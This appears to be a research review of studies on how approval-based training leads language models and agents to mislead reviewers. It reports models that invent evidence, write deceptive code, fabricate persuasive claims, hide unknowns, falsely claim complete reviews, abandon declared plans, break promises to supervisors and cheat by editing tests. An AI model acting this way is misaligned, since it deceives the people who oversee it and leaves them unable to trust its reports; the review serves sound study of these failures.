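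The reading task had two versions of the training reward. One came from a model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other from a model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This rule agreed with evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

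Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The programming task had ten, all students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs the models gave for 250 questions before and after training. They didn't know which outputs came from before training and which from after, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

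| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be explained by a change in which questions the model got wrong.

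The approval and error figures also show roughly where the extra approvals went. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct and $t$ the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve. Wrong outputs that evaluators approve add equally to approval and to error, so they cancel in the difference:

$$\text{approval} - \text{error} = c\,(2t - 1)$$

With the general reward model, this difference rose by 2.0 points, and in programming it fell by 0.1. If $c$ stayed about the same, $t$ hardly moved, and nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, the difference fell by 9.6 points. If about half the answers were correct, evaluators' acceptance rate for right answers fell by roughly 10 points, and they accepted many more wrong ones.

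Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

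### How the trained models misled people

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it made up after training was more convincing. When asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking that a quotation was real was no longer enough to catch the error.

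Before training, the model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, its arguments supported one answer throughout, and the flaws in its reasoning were subtler.

The trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but found the mistake in the earlier model's clearly structured program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their tests instead of reading the code. The programs also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

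Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' method did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### Training on correctness instead

Comparing a model before and after training doesn't prove that the stand-in reward caused the change, because any additional training might make a model more fluent and so more convincing. An appendix to the study addresses this by training the models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test.

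Evaluators judged 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the stand-in rewards. This is the study's best evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the reward but kept the task and general training method the same.

The programming task supports this better than the reading task. In reading, the correctness reward did not depend on the argument, so the model had no incentive to argue well, and evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. This limits the comparison with the other reward, which depended heavily on the argument. The programming comparison is cleaner because both rewards came from running tests on the same kind of output, one using the two easiest tests and the other using all of them. With all the tests, evaluators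 became more confident and also better calibrated.

### The faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) had planned to build on the experiment. When they reran the code for the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to two faults.

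The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument without the passage, so they could assess how plausible the argument sounded but not whether it was true. The code cut the passage off after about 480 tokens, so the model in training received only the beginning. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Under these conditions, a model can do little to raise its reward except argue more persuasively.

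Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it could read long texts, and also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they again withheld or shortened the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in their rerun of the original code.

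One definition of reward hacking requires reward to rise while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues reported a weaker pattern, in which approval rose and accuracy barely changed. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance would not count as reward hacking under that definition, but it would still have become more convincing without becoming more correct.

The rerun covered one of the three original setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues also found that the original experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. These limits make the programming result less certain than it first appeared, but they didn't retrain the programming model without them, and nobody has shown that the result disappears.

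The original team replied that they had limited the reward models' information by design. They argued that a person with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. The first point is reasonable for a study of weak reviewers, but it doesn't support the claim to have tested a *standard* RLHF setup, particularly since the paper mentioned neither restriction. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they do dispute how much this experiment reveals about the size of the effect in ordinary training.

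The disagreement between these results tells us more about plan approval than either result alone. Training improved the model's argument when the grader saw only that argument, and improved the answer when the grader could compare it with its source. The covariance formula predicts both results, because training can make correct answers more common only if they tend to earn higher rewards. A reviewer who sees only the planner's account of a migration is in much the same position as the grader who saw only the argument.

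But the experiment closest to plan approval, with a well-informed model and a poorly informed grader, is missing. A planner usually has the logs and the reviewer doesn't, whereas Chandna and colleagues either gave the full passage to both the model and the grader or withheld it from both. A model with the passage could answer correctly, which the original model usually could not, but a grader without the passage would still have no way to reward it for doing so.

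### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the version that the majority chose. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The audience compared the messages as written, and El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful.

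Once training was finished, GPT-4o compared the messages with their source material. The table gives the share that it flagged as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
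| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The false claims were often small. Before training, the model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After the model was trained on choices, its pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials". After it was trained on comments as well, its pitch described the case as silicone, which the product description did not support. In a post about a bombing, the trained model raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

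El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which look large because the starting rates are low. One of their main figures, a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The largest changes in false content were on social media, where the two models moved in opposite directions.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, the models won at least as often on average and misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. The approval gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that such training makes messages more appealing,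 but weaker evidence that it makes them less truthful.

A later experiment with a more direct reward found a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for how far it shifted a receiver's belief. Against a receiver set up to be stubborn, the shift Qwen3-8B achieved rose from 0.37 to 0.86, and the number of claims it fabricated more than doubled.

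The model fabricated more when the receiver was harder to convince. After 100 training steps, it used false information 73% of the time against a neutral receiver and nearly 100% of the time against a stubborn one. Lang and colleagues showed in theory that suspicion can also push a system towards wasteful displays of good work. A company that makes its reviewers tougher without giving them any way to check a plan could get more fabricated evidence.

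Changing the reviewer after training may not help much either. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to persuade one version of Llama also became better at persuading models from two other developers, so it had evidently learned something more general than the quirks of one model.

### Political persuasion and factual accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of persuasion, reports experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Most participants discussed an issue with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a given position. The researchers measured opinions before and after on a 100-point scale. They also checked 466,769 factual claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professional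 fact-checkers.

In one method, which resembles approval training, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two versions of Llama 3.1, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

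The reward model only chose among replies and never changed the chatbot, so the loss of accuracy came from selection rather than shading, in the terms used earlier for cost estimates. The study does show that the replies people find most persuasive are slightly less accurate on average, and training on the same scores would reinforce those replies. But it didn't test how far accuracy would fall under such training.

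In another condition, Hackenburg and colleagues changed the chatbots' weights by training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points, while persuasion barely changed. This may not count against the argument, even though the training used only conversations that had worked, because many of them came from GPT-4o and the Llama models may have copied a more accurate model. If so, the source of the examples mattered more than the rule for choosing them.

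Persuasive chatbots seem to have been less accurate mainly because they made more claims, rather than because inaccuracy itself was persuasive. The responses chosen by the reward model contained about one more checkable claim per conversation, and across prompting strategies each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. False claims also did not predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account.

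That suggests training could produce misleading plans even if the planner doesn't lower its risk figure. If reviewers are reassured by details such as copying speeds, data checks and results from similar migrations, training will favour plans with more of them. If the planner then runs out of details it can support and starts adding doubtful ones, the plan becomes less accurate, even though no reviewer preferred false details to true ones.

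Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. This comparison is weak evidence about approval rewards, because the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in training.

### From checkable answers to forecasts

Some of these findings should apply fairly directly to plans, because plan reviewers also work quickly and often depend on the planner's own explanation. The equivalent of an invented quotation would be a claim that a trial copy finished without errors when nobody had run one. A planner could also learn to mention the risks that reviewers usually ask about while describing the copying step so that its gap is hard to notice.

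The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Most of the training experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far weaker than those that now write plans for long tasks. A stronger planner could be more persuasive, but it would also be better able to improve the migration itself. Chandna and colleagues' rerun shows that a model may earn approval honestly when it is able to and the grader can recognise honest work.

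Every study of accuracy also had something to check the outputs against, such as the benchmark's tests, the product description or a fact-checker's search. A reviewer who reads that a migration has a 5% chance of losing a day of orders has nothing similar to check the estimate against. The reviewer has to judge it before the outcome is known, like someone who rates shopping advice before trying the product.

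The outcome of a single migration also doesn't show whether the stated risk was accurate. Detecting that a stated risk of 5% was really 10% would take about 185 runs of the same migration by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power). A developer could do this on copies of the database, but not for every plan in a training set. Cost is easier to check, since the company learns what an approved migration cost as soon as it is finished.

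Other parts of a plan can be checked against a correct answer at review time. Experts with the server logs and plenty of time could establish whether the copying step has a gap, or whether the planner left out a failed trial. A developer could then repeat Wen and colleagues' design with plans from before and after approval training, and count how often hurried reviewers accept the flawed ones. The correctness reward that worked best in that study can't be applied to the risk figure at review time, because nobody yet knows the correct figure.

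## Evidence on what is left out: drawbacks, doubts and unfinished work

The experiments on persuasion mostly counted wrong answers and false claims. A risk statement can mislead a reviewer without containing either, because most of what belongs in it is unfavourable and the planner can leave it out. The migration plan might not mention that orders get lost during the copying, that nobody knows how the new server performs on a busy day, or that the planner never finished reading the old server's settings. Approval training could suppress some of these facts more than others. The evidence also varies, because some researchers compared a model before and after a known change in training, while others could only observe finished models whose training they knew little about.

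### Drawbacks and unknowns in a simulated shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used 3,600 shopping scenarios to test how approval training affects the way a language model reports unfavourable facts. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for its truth. In each scenario, the customer sees only the prices of three products and asks the model which has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The model also has a list of each product's features.

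The researchers set the requested feature of the cheapest product to present, absent or unspecified and kept everything else the same. They chose the cheapest product because customers are happiest when it has the feature, so falsely claiming that it does pleases them most. Another language model then classified each reply as claiming the feature was present, claiming it was absent, or leaving the question open.

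Liang and colleagues ran the test on two small models, Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, before and after RLHF. The training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction rather than their satisfaction in hindsight. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

| Feature in the model's list | Said it was present | Left it open | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
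| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its false claims that the feature was present rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the list didn't specify it and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the list said it was absent. Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's replies the top rating.

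Since the three situations were equally common, the table also shows how far a customer could trust each kind of reply. When Llama-3-8b said that a product had the feature, its answer matched the product's list 73% of the time before training and only 39% after. That is hardly better than the 33% a customer would get by assuming that every product has the feature. The trained model said no much less often, but when it did, its answer matched the list 79% of the time, compared with 75% before. If approval training affects plans in the same way, reviewers can still believe the risks that a plan lists, but they can infer very little from a plan that lists none.

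In one scenario, the customer insisted on an OLED television, but the list gave no panel type for two of the three sets. Before training, the model reported that this information was missing and offered to look for other options. After training, it wrote that those two sets could offer deeper blacks and a wider viewing angle, and did not mention the missing panel type.

The researchers also checked whether the model had lost track of the facts. They put the question to it in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to the answer as a measure of its belief, $p$. They compared this with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

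$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs, or consistently reverse them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't become much more confused about the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

This is close to the twin comparison that separates shading from error in cost estimates, because it compares the same model trained with and without the approval reward. It lacks a copy trained for equally long on a different reward. But a general loss of skill is an unlikely explanation, since the model got better at saying yes when the feature was present.

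### Why unknowns matter most for risk

A risk statement mostly covers what the planner doesn't know. If the planner had proof that the migration loses orders, it would probably change the steps, and if it had proof that no order can be lost, there would be no risk to state, so the risks left to state are those nobody has tested. A planner with the shop model's habit would turn "nobody has tried this copying method with live orders" into "this method preserves live orders".

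Nothing in the logs contradicts that claim, so a reviewer who compares the plan with the planner's records may find nothing wrong. The claim is still an understatement, because the evidence leaves some risk open and the plan includes none. It also removes the reviewer's reason to order a trial. Suppose one migration in ten has a hidden fault that would lose \$50,000 in orders, and a \$1,000 trial would always reveal the fault in time for a free repair. A reviewer who knows the method is untested can order the trial and save \$4,000 on average, but one who reads that the method preserves orders has no reason to do so.

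Liang and colleagues also report that training increased false claims more when the fact was unknown than when it was bad, but this depends on the measure. For Llama-3-8b, the odds of a false yes grew about 21-fold for unspecified features and 16-fold for absent ones, and the rise in percentage points was also larger for unspecified features (64 against 56). However, the rate of false claims grew nearly sixfold for absent features and fourfold for unspecified ones, because the rate for absent features started lower. The trained model was most often wrong about unspecified features.

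An unspecified feature is simpler than a risk, because the shop could look it up and get a yes or no answer. Nobody has run the same test on a planner that has to state a probability, so the size of the effect on an estimate such as 10% is unknown.

### True statements with the drawback missing

Liang and colleagues use the term *paltering* for misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. They had a language model look for it, along with unverified claims, empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers. In the shop, RLHF increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague qualifiers by 26.8%. The increases on two other sets of prompts, one covering 100 assistant roles and the other political questions, were much smaller, at about 4% to 10%.

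The researchers then estimated how much each kind of language reduced the value evaluators got from their purchases. Before training, paltering and unverified claims had similar effects, at −0.49 and −0.58. After training, the effect of paltering grew to −0.89, while that of unverified claims stayed about the same, at −0.53. A fact-checker who tests each sentence of a plan would catch unverified claims more easily than paltering, although paltering did more harm after training.

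These labels are less reliable than the counts of false yes answers. Human raters agreed only slightly more than chance on which kinds of language each reply contained, though the automated judge matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases.

A reply can also mention a drawback and present it as an advantage. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to pitch an investment fund with high risks and opaque strategies, and a customer suggested that the risks weren't a concern. The model answered that greater risk often comes with high returns and that the lack of transparency lets the fund stay flexible. The model had been instructed to sell, so its reply is not evidence about training. But it shows why counting the risks a plan mentions would be a poor test of candour, since a plan that describes a missing backup as a way to keep a migration fast would still count as mentioning it.

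### How graders score doubt

A planner with thin evidence should say it is unsure. Earlier studies suggested that admitting uncertainty lowers reward. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024) that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual to people without making them more factual. Leng and colleagues attached confidence ratings to answers and found that reward models were commonly biased against uncertainty.

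More recent reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a widely used leaderboard. They took questions from four collections covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one. The table shows how much less often correct answers outscored wrong ones when hedged than when unhedged, before and after a repair the researchers propose.

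| Reward model | Loss of accuracy from hedging | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |

The average loss was 22.6 percentage points. The reward models usually marked down doubt even when the answer was wrong, which is when doubt is most useful. On MMLU, a large set of academic questions, the leaderboard's top model scored a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one only 2.4% of the time. It also penalized hedging almost regardless of whether the doubt was justified, scoring a direct correct answer above a hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could identify the right answer itself and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

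The covariance formula predicts that training a planner on such scores would make expressions of doubt rarer. Fein and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train any language model on the scores. The shop experiment fits the prediction. Across its three situations, the share of Llama-3-8b's replies that left the question open fell from 32% to 6% after RLHF. But that training also rewarded good news, so the fall can't be attributed to a dislike of hedging alone.

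Fein and colleagues tested a hedging phrase and labels for low, medium and high confidence, but no probabilities. A statement like "there is a 10% chance of losing a day of orders" differs from "I'm not entirely sure" because it makes a definite claim, and a grader may reward it for being precise. A developer would therefore have to check separately how a reward model scores probabilities.

The repair works inside the reward model. The researchers average its internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length one, that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from the activity $\mathbf{h}$ that each new answer produces:

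$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. This almost eliminated the penalty, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The top model also treated doubt more sensibly. On MMLU, it now favoured the direct version of a correct answer 65% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't.

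A similar repair was less dependable for the confidence labels. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether that model could pick the right answer itself. The full repair raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing only half of the component left the second model's correlation about the same as before the repair. A developer would therefore have to tune the repair for each reward model.

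The reward models' tendency to agree with the user was hard to fix this way. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers couldn't reduce this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other problems. A manager who asks for a migration and adds that it should only take a day might therefore get a plan with a one-day estimate.

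A list of risks can also lose reward because it makes the plan longer. Developers trained several newer reward models not to favour long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that this training had gone too far. The AllenAI model picked the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was long-winded. A planner trained on such scores might drop a paragraph about lost orders even if no grader objected to the risk itself.

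### Work reported as finished

A planner that writes "I read every configuration file and found no conflicts" is describing both its work and the risk in its plan. If it read only half the files, the risk of a conflict is higher than the sentence suggests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make such claims falsely. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a collection of files and report how it did so. The five tasks are a security audit, a check of server configurations, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief for a software team.

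The researchers tested twelve models, eight of them commercial, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6. All the files fit in each model's context window, and all the tools worked. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line found only in that file, so a partial reading counted. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers also planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would report them.

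| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something in every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. Even if every agent that looked at all the files had said so, more than half of the claims of a full review would have been false. The rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a full review, while Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the skipped files.

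The agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. A grader that counted only the defects found would still give these honest reports the lowest average scores.

Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations but test neither. The first is *specification gaming*, which is essentially reward hacking. If a grader reads only the final report, an agent that admits skipping files probably scores lower than one that claims to have finished. The second is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which training fails to distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. If the training tasks were short enough that agents always did the work they reported, an agent that learned to finish the work and one that learned to report it finished would have earned the same reward. They would behave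 differently only on long tasks. Having graders check the record of the work would address specification gaming. To address goal misgeneralisation, a developer would also need training tasks long enough for agents to be inclined to stop early.

The agents may simply have lost track of what they had read. Smyth and colleagues chose a definition that doesn't depend on intent, so their counts include honest mistakes. But each agent had the necessary evidence in its context, and stronger models within the Claude and GPT families were no more forthcoming about incomplete reviews than weaker ones.

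In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to hand parts of the review to other agents. Delegation increased the number of files read, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete still misled the reader. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI had also tried to correct the problem in training by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still produced misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare them with versions that never had this training, so it may still have helped somewhat.

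The benchmark's rates don't apply to agent work in general. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the defects because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The reports also all describe work already done. A plan based on a review of the existing system would contain the same kind of claim, but planners might make such claims more or less often.

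In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in agents he has used. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both since replaced by newer versions, on large tasks whose results are hard to check. The agents tended to skip the harder parts, where a failure would have been obvious, and then gave long lists of what they had done. When they mentioned an omission, they often put it in a limitations section that didn't make clear they had simply skipped part of the task. He almost never saw an agent say it might have done a poor job.

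When Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted right away that it hadn't. This counts against the idea that agents merely lose track of unfinished work, at least for these models. It also suggests that a reviewer could learn a lot by asking a planner what it hasn't checked. The approval screens described earlier don't include that question.

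He reports, with less confidence, that agents seemed reluctant to run tests that might expose flaws in their own work, such as trying out a whole program instead of its separate parts. A planner that behaved this way would avoid the trial that might reveal lost orders. He also found that agents with a budget used it as an excuse to stop early. If planners do this, an approved cost limit could hide unfinished work, because the project would come in under budget with parts missing.

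Greenblatt guesses that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. This is one experienced user's judgment, based on unusually difficult and autonomous work, and he says the problem probably shows up much less in ordinary programming. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but was more pessimistic about tasks on which even human experts often disagree.

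### Plans that agents do not follow

In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote a plan that listed the changes and included testing them. It then added new versions of most functions without making the program use them, and ran no tests. In its report, it described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility.

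Many stated risks assume that the agent will carry out a precaution. Suppose the migration plan puts the chance of losing orders at 2% because the planner will first run a trial copy. If the planner skips the trial, that figure is too low, though it may have been accurate for the plan as written.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents keep to their plans. Three openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, wrote a plan for each task and then worked through it one action at a time, with the plan in view but nothing forcing them to follow it. A program then compared the actions with the plan. A run passed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

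| Type of task | Runs that kept to the plan | With more than ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 21.5–27.4% | 0% |
| Real software bugs | 12.1–25.4% | 0–3.6% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28.2–44.6% | 4.2–11.3% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42.2–67.9% | 5.4–32.5% |

The ranges cover the three models. Some figures for long plans come from very few runs, but in all twelve combinations of model and task type, agents also kept to six- or seven-step plans less often than to four- or five-step ones.

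Leaving a plan isn't dishonest in itself. An agent that finds the cup in the first cupboard has no reason to open the second, and a good engineer changes a plan when the server behaves unexpectedly. The program's verdicts are also uncertain. On 100 runs that two people checked by hand, it agreed with each of them only modestly, about as well as they agreed with each other. The results are weak evidence about candour, but they show that a reviewer who approves a list of steps can't assume these agents will carry them out. When they don't, the cost figure, which tends to be too low anyway, is for different work from what the agent does.

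Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans for the household tasks, and found that the ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded, with correlations no stronger than 0.18 in either direction. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 and succeeded 64% of the time when software carried them out step by step. When the model instead tried several plans and picked the best attempt, the average rating was only 2.53, but the success rate was 91%. Most ratings were close to the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Even so, a developer who used such ratings as an approval reward would be training on a score that barely predicts success.

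Software can make an agent follow its plan more reliably than a prompt can. When DeepSeek broke a household task into parts and a program assigned each part in turn, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 48% when it only had a plan in view. But it completed every part of its plan in only 37% of the tasks, because the plans were long and the number of actions was limited. A company could enforce a precaution such as the trial copy by having software block the migration until the trial has run, much as the laboratory's software blocks injections beyond the approved number.

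### How far training explains the omissions

These studies support very different conclusions about training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment that changed what a model believed about its grader.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What this shows about training |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | The same models before and after RLHF | Training for customer satisfaction came with many more false assurances |
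| Fein and colleagues | Scores for the same answers with and without a hedge | The scores penalise doubt, but nobody trained a model on them here |
| Smyth and colleagues | Twelve finished models | Misleading reports are common, from an unknown cause |
| Oota and colleagues | Ways of carrying out plans, with three finished models | Nothing about the effect of training |
| Højmark and colleagues | Opposite beliefs about the grader, early and late in one training run | Honesty depended more on those beliefs late in the run |

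The experiment used *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different points in training. These came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers further trained each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. The documents described what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, but never how an AI system behaves, so the model had no example to copy.

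They then gave the model a coding task in which it first had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. In one of the coding runs, the late checkpoint made the promise and then broke it. Its reasoning before the promise cited the leadership's view that a broken commitment is a failure, and concluded that the grader would run tests that an honest refusal would fail.

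The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task. It had done so about as often before seeing any documents, so these did not make it less honest. Its behaviour did change when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. One interpretation is that the checkpoint already acted as if only completion counted.

Later checkpoints might also just be better at learning from documents. To test for something like this, the researchers used harmless choices of coding style and set the grader's preference against that of users, the leadership or European law. The grader's influence grew during the run, while contests without the grader changed comparatively little. A general improvement in learning from documents should have affected both.

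Redwood Research supplied two models that allowed a more direct test of what training does. It had trained both on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the grader's supposed preference shifted one choice of coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The known difference between each model and its original was the training, but the comparison measured coding style, not honesty.

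The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. The documents described an automated code grader, not a person approving plans, and the training run didn't reward the model for getting a risk statement approved. The experiment therefore supports a mechanism but doesn't measure how often planners hide risks.

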